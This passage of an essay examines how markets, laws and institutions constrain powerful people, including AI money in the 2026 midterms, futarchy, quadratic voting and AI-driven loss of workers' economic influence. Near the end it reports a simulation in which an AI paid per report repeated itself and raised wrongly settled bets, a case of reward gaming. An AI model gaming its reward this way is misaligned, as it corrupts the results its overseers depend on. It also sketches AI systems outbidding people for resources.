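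Experts disagreed about the remedy as well. *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* reports that in 1998 the economist Adam Posen wanted the Bank to aim for 3% inflation, while Paul Krugman suggested 4%. Turner (2016), in *Will Japan's negative interest rates boost inflation?*, argued that neither negative interest rates nor more money creation would be enough to overcome the forces pushing prices down. Whoever was right, Yudkowsky's main point is that a price can show that investors expect a country to do badly without giving anyone the means or the motive to fix the cause.

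### When voters chose the policy

The same market pressure that stopped Truss can stop leaders from doing what voters elected them to do. The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argued in *Buying Time* (2013) that indebted governments answer to both citizens and creditors. Citizens each have one vote every few years, while creditors can sell their bonds on any day, have influence in proportion to their money, and often live abroad. The unequal budgets that determine what workers make can therefore also affect what a parliament does.

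Clinton is a better example for this objection than Truss. She became prime minister through a vote of Conservative Party members, and her party hadn't promised to abolish the top rate of tax at the previous election, whereas Clinton had promised his tax cut to the whole country. Defenders of his decision to drop it reply that the economy did very well afterwards. That may justify the decision, but his voters hadn't asked bond traders to make it.

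A lender who refuses a government a loan doesn't forbid its plans. The government can still raise taxes to pay for them, and voters who want more spending without higher taxes are asking someone else to take a risk. This defense of lenders is fair in normal times but weaker in a panic, when fear alone can raise a country's interest rate so far that it can't repay debts it could otherwise have managed.

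Lenders may also care about fewer things than Streeck's argument suggests. The political scientist Layna Mosley interviewed and surveyed fund managers in the 1990s. She found that in rich countries they watched a few broad measures, such as inflation and the size of the deficit, and paid little attention to how governments spent their money. They were stricter with poorer countries. In 2002, when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva looked likely to win Brazil's presidency, investors feared he would default, and the currency lost about 40% of its value in ten months. Lula published a letter promising to honour the country's contracts. After winning, he kept that promise and greatly expanded cash payments to poor families.

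Lenders mainly care whether they will get their money back. That left Lula free to help the poor, but it would leave a crueller president just as free to do harm. If a policy persecutes a small minority without affecting the deficit, as may happen, it won't raise the interest the government pays.

Richard Danzig has classed markets, bureaucracies and machines as artificial intelligences. At a dinner described in O'Reilly's essay, he asked whether markets would go on disciplining the state or the state would discipline markets. O'Reilly thinks markets still have the upper hand in the West, because governments have to borrow at rates the bond market sets. He also expected the economic consequences of the Iran war to show how powerful this discipline is. But the test is whether economic damage makes a leader stop, since a war can do enormous damage without disciplining anyone, as Angell's readers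 found out in 1914.

O'Reilly writes that Xi has at least partly brought China's markets under his control, and that the United States is keen to do the same. An American president can already reward friendly companies and threaten others. He would find it harder to reward or threaten bond investors, because his government has to sell trillions of dollars of bonds every year, many of them to foreigners who can refuse to buy.

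## How do powerful people change the rules of the market?

Every market check on a powerful person depends on some law. Corporate raiders found it harder to buy badly run American companies after the states rewrote their takeover laws. A newcomer can undercut a rich firm only if it can get a licence, and investors can object to a wasteful project only if the company has to publish its losses. A powerful person who dislikes how a market affects him can therefore change his plans or try to change the law.

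The economist and venture capitalist Bill Janeway expects many people to try to change the market's rules through the law. In comments quoted in *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, he describes markets and politics as two overlapping systems for allocating resources. He expects people who dominate one to try to "carry their power over to the other", and people who lose in one to seek revenge through the other.

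### From a fortune to a law and back

The first half of Janeway's remark describes a cycle. Wealthy people buy access to officials, or public office itself, and use it to change a rule. The new rule makes them wealthier, and they can then buy more access.

Thaksin Shinawatra moved from business into government in Thailand, and his family then profited from a rule his government changed. He made a fortune in mobile phones, founded a political party in 1998 and became prime minister in 2001. In January 2006 his government raised the limit on foreign ownership of telephone companies from 25% to 49%. Within days his family sold its stake in Shin Corporation to Singapore's state investment company and its partners for about $1.9 billion, and paid no tax on the sale.

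Most rich people don't run for office, but they can get meetings with officials by donating to political campaigns. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. The members had all donated to political campaigns, but only some of the offices, chosen at random, learned this before replying. Senior officials attended the meetings three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

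Lobbying can pay extremely well when it succeeds. In 2004 Congress let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied 93 companies that had lobbied for this and estimated that they saved $220 for every dollar spent on lobbying. The usual return is lower, because companies also lobby for many rules that never pass.

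The losers often have little reason to fight back. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that import limits and other supports for sugar growers cost American consumers $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. This is about $10 a person, so hardly anyone would write to Congress or hire a lobbyist over it. Because there are few growers, the policy is worth a great deal to each of them.

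### The president's health

Under Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades, a company's profits could depend heavily on its ties to him. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman used rumours about Suharto's health to estimate how much those ties were worth. Profits are a poor guide, since a company may spend most of what it gains from its connections on keeping them. But if a company's value depends on a ruler, news that he may be dying should lower its share price more than other companies'.

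Consultants in Jakarta had scored the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 according to how much their profits depended on political connections. Companies linked to Suharto's children scored 5. Fisman matched these scores to 79 listed companies and found six occasions between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about Suharto's health reached the stock exchange. Better-connected companies did worse each time. In July 1996, for example, each extra point on the scale lowered a company's return by almost one percentage point.

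The gap was wider when the rumour was more alarming. If the news lowered the whole market by 1%, a company's shares fell by about another 0.28% for each extra point on the scale. Investment bankers told Fisman that the market would probably fall by 20% if Suharto died suddenly. In that case, the best-connected companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least connected. Fisman warns that this estimate goes far beyond the rumours he observed. He also checked whether connected companies lost more value after any bad news, but found no such pattern after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997.

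Investors therefore seem to have known fairly well which companies depended on the president. Their knowledge didn't weaken him, and it may have helped his friends, because a company with a high share price can raise money more cheaply. When a market is accurate, a corrupt connection raises a company's share price for as long as the connection is profitable.

Connections to any one politician are probably worth less where many people share power. Fisman cites an earlier study of the unexpected death of Henry Jackson, an American senator. Shares in companies with ties to Jackson fell, and shares in companies with ties to his successor on the Armed Services Committee rose, but both effects were small, probably because American companies usually have other politicians to turn to.

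### Whose opinions predict policy?

Share prices show what a connection is worth to a company, but not how often rich people get the laws they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they measured support among people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income and the main lobby groups, then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

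A change happened about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. After Gilens and Page allowed for the views of affluent people and lobby groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the richer group got its way only 53% of the time. Omar Bashir added that the statistical model explained only a small part of what the government did, and could easily miss middle-income people's influence when their views were so close to those of richer people.

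Gilens and Page replied that if middle-income people get what they want only when richer people want it too, they are lucky rather than influential. This is a fair point, but the 53% figure makes it hard to believe that affluent people simply dictate policy.

Someone at the 90th percentile of income isn't a powerful person in this report's sense. In 2012 that meant a household income of about $146,000, which many married couples of schoolteachers earned. Much richer people may have quite different views. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, and 40% of them thought the minimum wage should be high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78% of the public. Pollsters also rarely ask about obscure rules, such as the tax rate on profits brought home from abroad, and a few rich people may have the most influence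 over these.

### Does money win elections?

American law lets committees called super PACs raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs spent $2.7 billion of the $4.4 billion that outside groups spent on federal races in 2023 and 2024, according to the US election regulator (FEC, 2025).

A few people provided much of the money. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* lists Elon Musk first, with $291.5 million, followed by the banking heir Timothy Mellon with $197 million and the casino owner Miriam Adelson with $148.3 million. Musk was worth more than $250 billion at the time, so he gave roughly 0.1% of his fortune. For a family with $200,000, the same share would be about $200.

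Musk's candidate, Donald Trump, won and put Musk in charge of cutting government spending. But it is hard to tell how much the money helped, because donors like to back people who are going to win anyway. To separate the two effects, the economist Steven Levitt published a study in 1994 of pairs of candidates who ran against each other for Congress more than once, since their talents and local reputations would have changed little between races. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, raised a candidate's share of the vote by at most about a third of a percentage point.

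Kalla and Broockman later combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact, such as letters, phone calls and visits, did not, on average, change people's choice of candidate in general elections. Campaigns did sometimes persuade people in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels to choose. In other research, television advertising had small effects on presidential races and larger ones on races for lower offices. A donor therefore has the best chance of changing a result in a primary that few people are following.

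People who made their money from AI mostly spent it on primaries in 2026. They paid for two rival networks of committees, which NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Investors such as Marc Andreessen, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI safety advocates |
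| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on official filings, puts the group's spending lower, at $37.3 million for or against candidates in 50 races. Larger totals can count the same money twice when one committee passes it to another, or include advertisements that don't mention a candidate.

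The network's record of 41 wins out of 48 is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis published a few days before the vote, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one Democratic race in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had written the state's AI safety law.

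Leading the Future spent only about $8.2 million against Bores, so his supporters at Public First must have spent about $13 million, yet he lost. People often describe his loss as a victory for Leading the Future's money, but if money decided the race, it wasn't because the winning side spent more.

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, than on any other general election candidate. It spent $5.2 million on her, according to Citation Needed, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

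Cryptocurrency companies, which had shown the AI investors how to run this kind of campaign, lost too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI money had backed the loser in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Across the twelve, the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money went to one Senate race in Ohio, where crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown. Democrats also had a very good year, so these defeats don't show that the money had no effect.

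Money can also influence politicians without changing who wins elections. After the 2024 election, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". A senator who believes that may vote for the industry's bills before anyone spends money against him. Brown's victory probably made such threats less frightening, and politicians now have reason to fear voters too. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good.

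Politicians don't always do what their backers want, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. This matters less to a donor who only wants to stop a law, because a federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. A few allies in key positions may be enough to block it.

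Leading the Future needs to do more than block bills, because it wants Congress to pass a single federal law that would override stricter state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### Technology that a ruler can't afford

A ruler can also keep out a new technology, even one that would make his country much richer. In works including *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers have most to fear from inventions that might lead to their losing power. They argue that a ruler who is sure of staying in power has no need to block an invention to protect businesses that would lose money, because he can tax the richer economy.

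Suppose a country's income is 100 a year and its king takes a fifth of it. If he has a 90% chance of keeping his throne, he can expect 18. Railways would raise the national income to 150 and his share to 30, but they would also bring workers into the cities and spread new ideas. If that cut his chance of keeping the throne to 50%, he could expect only 15, so he would forbid the railways even though they would raise the country's income by half.

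If the railways lowered his chance of survival only to 80%, he could expect an income of 24 and would let people build them. A king who is likely to fall anyway also has little reason to block them. If his chance of survival dropped from 30% to 25%, his expected income would still rise from 6 to 7.5. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect the most obstruction from rulers in between, who have power worth protecting but could lose it if they allowed the change.

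In an ordinary market, the people who would gain from the railways could pay the king to accept them, since they gain far more than he loses. But once he has lost his throne, they have no reason to keep paying him. If he keeps the throne, he may take their profits after they have laid the track. Both sides know this, and neither can make a credible promise, so the deal fails even though everyone could be better off.

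Acemoglu and Robinson's examples include Francis I of Austria, who reportedly refused a railway in case it brought revolution into the country, and Nicholas I of Russia. In 1842 Russia's only important railway was a short line from St Petersburg to the tsar's nearby palaces. Russia built railways much faster after losing the Crimean War in 1856. This fits the theory, because a foreign enemy makes backwardness dangerous to the ruler too.

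The Russian case is less clear-cut than this suggests. Nicholas approved a railway from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1842, against the advice of several ministers. Russia was also poor and very large, so it would have had fewer railways than Britain under any ruler. The argument explains why a ruler might refuse a profitable technology better than it shows how often rulers have done so.

### When rich people lose

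Rich people don't all want the same rules, which makes the cycle from wealth to rules much easier to break. In the 1840s a law protected British landowners by keeping out cheap foreign grain. Factory owners wanted cheaper food for their workers, partly to keep wages down, and paid for a national campaign against the law. Parliament repealed it in 1846, although landowners still held most of the seats.

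The fight over AI regulation has also divided rich people. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a group linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it goes towards elections. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics suspect the company of wanting rules that favor its own business. They may be right, but even a selfish rival can stop a company from writing the rules alone. Employees can also resist their leaders' political spending. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

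Competition between rich people protects the public only where they disagree. Both AI networks want the industry to grow, so neither was likely to campaign against data centres, the huge buildings of computers that AI systems run on. Voters opposed them instead, and 43 cities voted to restrict new ones. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted about 266,000 votes on local measures, 77% of them in favour of restrictions. They write for a campaigning outlet that dislikes the industry, but such a large margin is hard to attribute to bias.

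Some reforms have succeeded against the richest Americans. Congress passed the first national antitrust law in 1890 with only one vote against it, and in 1911 the Supreme Court used that law to break up John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. The company lost much of its control over the oil trade, but Rockefeller kept shares in the companies it was split into, and those shares rose so quickly that the breakup made him far richer.

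A government can also take a powerful person's fortune. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and gave money to opposition parties. The police arrested him in 2003, he spent ten years in prison, and the state ended up with most of his oil company. This took away Khodorkovsky's power but made Vladimir Putin more powerful.

Thaksin's sale of Shin Corporation set off huge protests, and the army overthrew him eight months later. In 2010 Thailand's Supreme Court ruled that he had used his office to enrich the company and confiscated about $1.4 billion. The judges let him keep roughly what he had owned before he became prime minister, so the amount confiscated closely matched his profits from power. The case reached court only because of the military coup.

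## Can markets be redesigned to judge goals?

A legislature can rewrite a market's rules to benefit the public, just as a prime minister can rewrite them to benefit his family. The simplest reforms change prices or how much money people have to spend. More ambitious ones would use betting to choose laws, or pay companies according to how well their customers' lives go.

### Taxing the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments should tax activities that harm outsiders. Suppose a factory dumps 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river, and each tonne does $30 of damage downstream. Treating the first tonne would cost the factory $1, the second $2, and so on up to $100 for the last. The owner treats nothing without a tax, but a tax of $30 a tonne leads him to treat 30 tonnes, which costs him $465 and prevents $900 of damage. He still dumps the other 70 tonnes and pays $2,100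 in tax. If $30 is the right estimate of the damage, this is the best outcome, because treating another tonne would cost more than the damage it prevented.

For seven months in 2006, Stockholm tested a tax of this kind by charging drivers to enter or leave the city centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but that September a narrow majority in the city voted to keep it.

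A tax makes an action more expensive without changing anyone's goal, so it has the least effect on people who badly want to do something harmful and can afford it. Meta has lost $19 billion in a single year on virtual reality, and an owner equally committed to a polluting project could pay a large tax bill. Nobody could set the right tax on some harms, such as invading a province. Some powerful people also refuse to pay. The American embassy in London owes more than £14 million in congestion charges by the city's count, but the embassy says the charge is a tax and that diplomats are therefore exempt.

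### Changing who has the money

When the bread buyers and the telescope buyer had equal budgets, most of the labour went into bread. Real governments use taxes and benefits to make budgets somewhat more equal. This can matter a great deal to a family that couldn't otherwise afford food, but it does much less to restrain the very rich.

Suppose a man has $200 billion, his investments earn 7% a year, and the government takes 2% of his wealth each year. After ten years he has about $320 billion instead of $390 billion. A 10% tax would cut his fortune to less than $140 billion, but he would have a strong reason to emigrate or fight the tax. According to the OECD, twelve of its members taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990 and only four did in 2017. A founder with special voting shares might also keep control of his company by selling ordinary shares to pay the tax.

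Redistribution hardly affects a dictator, who can spend the country's taxes without owning much himself. It also changes whose wants count but provides no way to judge whether those wants are good, since ten people with equal budgets might all spend them on cigarettes.

### Voting on goals and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy*, proposed giving betting markets a formal role in government. He thinks countries often adopt policies that experts could have told them were bad, and that betting would draw out what those experts know. Futarchy would work like this:

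1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. They might start with GDP and add things like health, leisure and the environment.
2. Someone proposes a policy.
3. Traders bet on how high welfare will be if the policy becomes law, and separately on how high it will be if it doesn't.
4. If the first price is clearly higher, the policy becomes law. Everyone who bet on the other possibility gets their money back.

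For example, suppose a contract will eventually pay $1 for each point on a welfare index. If it trades at $62 on the condition that the government builds a new port, and at $60 on the condition that it doesn't, the government builds the port.

Hanson would leave the judging of goals to voters. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he wants to change how democracies gather information but "leave the value part alone". If voters decided that welfare meant conquering neighbouring countries, traders would look for the policy most likely to achieve that.

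This makes the welfare measure an obvious target for a powerful person. Hanson's 2013 paper *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* therefore proposes that independent agencies measure welfare and that courts strike down some changes to its definition. Under the proposal, markets couldn't approve policies that substantially changed how the agencies measured welfare.

### Profiting from a bad decision

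A rich man might also bid up the price of a policy that benefits him. Other traders could then profit by betting against him. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that this can make prices more accurate, because the chance to win his money gives people a reason to do research. But refunds change a manipulator's incentives, since he can't lose money on a bet that the market cancels.

Suppose a government has two plans for reducing hospital infections and will choose the one with the higher market price. Contracts pay $1 if the chosen plan works, and trades on the other plan are void. Plan A trades at 78 cents and plan B at 30 cents, but one trader knows that A has an 80% chance of working and B a 60% chance. If he buys A, he can expect to make at most 2 cents a contract. If he instead sells A until it falls to 59 cents and buys B until it reaches 60 cents, the government picks B. His sales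 of A then cost him nothing, and he can expect to make up to 30 cents on each B contract. The country gets the worse plan unless somebody pushes A's price back above B's before trading ends.

According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found that even a trader with no stake in the decision can profit from this sort of manipulation. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a remedy in which every option has some chance of being selected, though the favourite can have by far the largest. With suitable payouts, honest forecasts then become the most profitable. However, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision-maker sometimes has to choose an option that looks worse. A hospital might accept that, but few people would want a government to choose between peace and war by lottery, even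 one time in a hundred.

### Correlation mistaken for cause

The blogger Dynomight makes a more basic objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which is that the price of a conditional bet reflects what tends to accompany a decision as well as what the decision would cause. Suppose Tesla's board uses conditional bets on the company's share price to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think that a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also that the chair would fire Musk only if she hated him enough to wreck the company. They would then expect a low share price if Musk were fired, even though firing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015 with bets on an American election and a nuclear attack.

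Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In Dynomight's example, traders bet on two coins, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A is the better bet on current information, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it, and they will get their money back.

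Bolton Bailey ran this experiment, and traders did bid B far above A. The final decision was a good one, since flipping B if it is always heads and A otherwise gives heads about 84% of the time. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Dynomight accepts that prices were right by the time the market closed, but points out that they could stay wrong to the end if nobody knew when it would close. Hanson agrees that prices mislead when new information arrives after people trade but before the decision, but he thinks real governments could avoid this. He proposes announcing the timing of decisions, letting insiders trade, and holding a new market just before each time a decision could be made.

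*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders can create a misleading correlation by themselves. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, welfare is 70 in a boom and 50 in a slump, and the bull would lower welfare by 1. If traders come to believe that countries build such things when times are good, the market might approve the bull in 90% of booms and 10% of slumps. Average welfare would then be 67 with the bull and 52 without it, making the bull look like an excellent investment. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would barely help. The bull would still win approval in 88% of booms and 12% of slumps, and the gap would shrink only from 15 points to about 14.

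This shows that such a belief could sustain itself, but not that it would be common. Traders might just as easily decide that only desperate governments build bulls. Either belief matters less when everyone already knows how the economy is doing. The essay's main business evidence, which it calls limited, comes from Ford, where traders were too optimistic about many possible car features, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test only promising ones.

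Its argument about wealthy manipulators is more worrying here. Suppose officials treat prices as advice, follow them 80% of the time, and settle the bets only in a randomly chosen 1% of cases. A contractor called Pork, Inc. bets to keep its market price high and so wins the contract about 79% of the time. It loses its bets only when it wins the contract in one of the random cases, which happens 0.5% of the time. Pork could risk about 158 times the contract's value and still expect to break even.

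### A trial with play money

Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, tried futarchy in 2025. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes how a group of 430 forecasters and an expert council each chose five of 22 projects to receive a grant of 100,000 of the network's tokens. The goal was to increase the value of the assets deposited on the network. The forecasters bet with play money, and the organisers gave established contributors larger budgets, according to Optimism's announcement of the trial.

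The two groups agreed on two projects. After 84 days, deposits had grown by about $32.5 million more in the forecasters' picks than in the council's. But most of this gap came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The forecasters also picked the worst performer among all the projects chosen. They had predicted that deposits in their five picks would grow by about $239 million, which was roughly $200 million too high. Both groups ranked Rocket Pool first or second, but its deposits stayed at zero.

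The trial is weak evidence that betting can choose grants about as well as a committee. One participant in the discussion thought the trial was unfair to the council, which had seen little more than a list of names, though Optimism said the council had been free to run its usual process. The organisers had already chosen larger deposits as the goal, so nobody was betting on whether that goal was worthwhile.

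### Buying votes

Quadratic voting does use prices to settle what people want. Glen Weyl, who has said that superintelligence is already all around us, helped to develop it. People can buy as many votes as they like, but the total cost is the square of the number of votes:

| Votes | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $4 | $3 |
| 8 | $64 | $15 |
| 9 | $81 | $17 |
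| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999 |

Suppose a new road would be worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 people in a town but cost each of 200 others $8,000. In an ordinary vote the road wins by 1,000 to 200, although it does $1.6 million of harm and only $1 million of good. Now suppose people can buy votes, and everyone thinks an extra vote has a 0.2% chance of deciding the result. An extra vote is worth $2 to each supporter, who buys one, and $16 to each opponent, who buys eight. The road loses by 1,600 to 1,000.

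Quadratic voting still uses dollars to measure how strongly people want things. A dollar matters less to a rich man, so he will buy more votes than a poor man who cares just as much. The rising price limits his influence, since he would have to spend $1 million to match a thousand people who spend $1 each. But if he can persuade a thousand people to cast one vote each for him, he only has to pay them $1,000 to cover the votes, plus whatever they want for their trouble. He could also use fake accounts, and judging by Optimism's bots, people would try this.

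Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the effect of wealth, though not of collusion. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives each used 100 credits to rank more than a hundred spending bills. An equal pay bill came first, but legislators still had to pass it. Even a perfect count of votes only adds up the goals that voters already have, so someone who passionately wants to persecute a minority can use more credits to vote for it than someone who mildly objects uses to vote against it.

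### Paying for better lives

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want markets to distinguish what people value from what they can't stop doing. They suggest that an AI system could act as an intermediary for thousands of customers. It would pay the company behind an AI assistant according to how much the assistant helped those customers flourish, as judged by their own values, instead of each customer paying a monthly fee. An app that kept people scrolling all night would then earn less than one that helped them see their friends. They also suggest higher taxes on what they call "human-antagonistic" activity, such as selling addictive products.

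But Edelman and colleagues leave open how to do the measuring in a way that companies can't manipulate. A gym could probably report more "sustained vitality" without making anyone healthier. The intermediary would also have a great deal of power, since it would decide which companies got paid.

They do describe one trial of a method for finding out what people value. A language model interviewed Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked people what they would pay attention to when making the choice, and then which of two values it would be wiser to follow. Of a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This suggests that people may be willing to accept such a process, but it doesn't show that the process improved anyone's life.

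Nothing would force a powerful person to take part. A company that dominates its market could refuse to deal with the intermediary, and a ruler doesn't depend on satisfied customers. Customers would also fund the payments, so suppliers would probably earn more by helping rich people flourish.

### Choosing an objective for the market

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing a whole market around a stated objective. AI systems that learn might gather evidence, stand ready to trade, help settle bets or adjust the trading rules. The designer chooses a quantity J, such as the accuracy of prices minus the cost of running the market, and looks for the design that maximizes J. Nobody may end up below a set minimum, which could be how well they do in the existing market.

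In a simulation of 40 small economies, designing these parts together raised J by 79%, from 2.62 when each part was tuned separately to 4.69. J rose in 37 of the 40 economies. A badly chosen reward backfired in the same simulation. When the system that gathered evidence earned money for each report, it repeated itself, and wrongly settled bets rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per economy. A trading rule that protected slow traders in the main simulation failed to protect them when Claude models did the trading. Nobody has yet tested the idea on real people.

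The designer also has to choose J, and Chen and colleagues don't expect better AI to settle that choice. "Deciding whose interests count requires more than greater capability," they write. Their minimum, that nobody may do worse than in the existing market, could also protect powerful people. The man with 91 telescopes would have to do at least as well as he does now, no matter how hungry the bread buyers are.

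### What no price can do

All of these designs need someone to adopt them and enforce the rules. Australia put a price on carbon in 2012, and a new government abolished it two years later. Software can't fully replace the people in charge. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that if markets choose proposals by their effect on the price of a crypto token, human reviewers still have to screen the proposals. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may decide which values go into a futarchy decision, even if everyone else approves it in a routine vote. Anyone rich enough to capture ordinary rule-makers might capture these people too.

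Elections, courts and term limits also depend on enforcement, but unlike a price, they can stop people who are willing and able to pay. If a country auctioned its presidency every four years, a president who could spend the treasury's money would usually win. A term limit would remove him no matter how much he was willing to pay.

Álvaro Uribe, for example, was a very popular president of Colombia. During his second term, his allies in Congress passed a law for a referendum that would have let him run for a third, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2010, and he left office that August. The ruling didn't change his goals, but he could no longer give orders as president. He soon became a fierce critic of his successor and later won a seat in the Senate.

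These institutions work best on people in public office. Voters can't remove the founder of a company, though a court can break up the company or send him to prison. Rulers can also abolish the limits on their own power. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to let Xi Jinping serve more than two terms as president. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to step down. He left the following month, after soldiers from neighbouring countries crossed the border.

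## What changes when AI does the work and the buying?

Yahya Jammeh left the Gambia partly because his army chief had said the troops wouldn't fight for him. Rulers need soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Most people also influence markets by earning wages and spending them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence if it becomes cheaper than people at most jobs. Nearly everything written about this is a forecast, though researchers have begun to measure how AI systems behave when they trade.

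### From wages to influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use a cup of coffee to explain how work and influence are connected. People in rich countries can easily buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas work to supply it, mostly for their own benefit. Their wages then let them buy what other people make. Pay for labour comes to about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending to about 70%. The economic part of the argument goes like this:

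1. The economy makes what people want largely because people have money to spend.
2. Most people get that money by working.
3. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, but AI may become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly all mental work.
4. Firms that keep their human staff will lose business to firms that don't.
5. Money will then stop flowing mainly to workers, and production will follow the money.

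This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In the milder version, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, much as the engine that ran on maize raised the price of food.

### Richer, with less say

Most people get their money from work, although pensioners and shareholders spend money too. Kulveit and colleagues call labour's share of American income remarkably stable, whereas Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research finding that it has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. Either way, workers still get more than half of that income. The fall began long before AI could do much work, so it is poor evidence about how AI will affect labour's share.

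*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that in a competitive economy, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Suppose workers get 60% of a total income of 100, and later 20% of a total income of 500. Their pay has risen from 60 to 100, but their share of the spending that steers production may have fallen by two-thirds. They might not notice or mind until their wages fell too. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. The simulation illustrates what could happen and doesn't estimate the timing.

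Employers may replace workers with AI even when those workers are also their customers, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models why. Suppose an industry has 100 similar firms. Replacing one worker with software saves her employer $30,000 a year, but she then spends $20,000 less on what the industry sells. That loss is spread across all 100 firms, so her old employer loses only about $200 in sales. It therefore replaces her, and the other firms do the same with their own workers.

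Owners could make up for the lost sales by spending two-thirds of their savings on the same goods. The paper finds that under realistic assumptions their spending reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. This fits the finding that the richest 1% of Americans consume only about a sixth of their income. Owners may invest the rest in data centres, which creates demand for chips and electricity but not for goods such as bread.

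### An economy with no workers

In McAllester's automated economy, nobody works, not even as a manager, and the aim is to maximise consumption weighted by price. Prices change as output changes, so whatever runs the economy has to keep measuring what people will pay, and people can influence it only by buying things.

McAllester doesn't say where the buyers get their money, but Kantorovich's theorem suggests it would come from land and other natural resources. Under the best plan, every process in use breaks even. In the bakery district, 100 sacks of flour worth $300 made $300 worth of bread, so the bakers kept nothing. Likewise, robots that other robots can build sell for what they cost to make. Across the whole economy, at the right shadow prices, everything that consumers buy is worth exactly as much as the land and other natural resources that went into it.

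Without wages, all income in this model would go to the owners of natural resources unless a government redistributed it. A real economy would also have patent income and temporary profits, but those would go to owners too.

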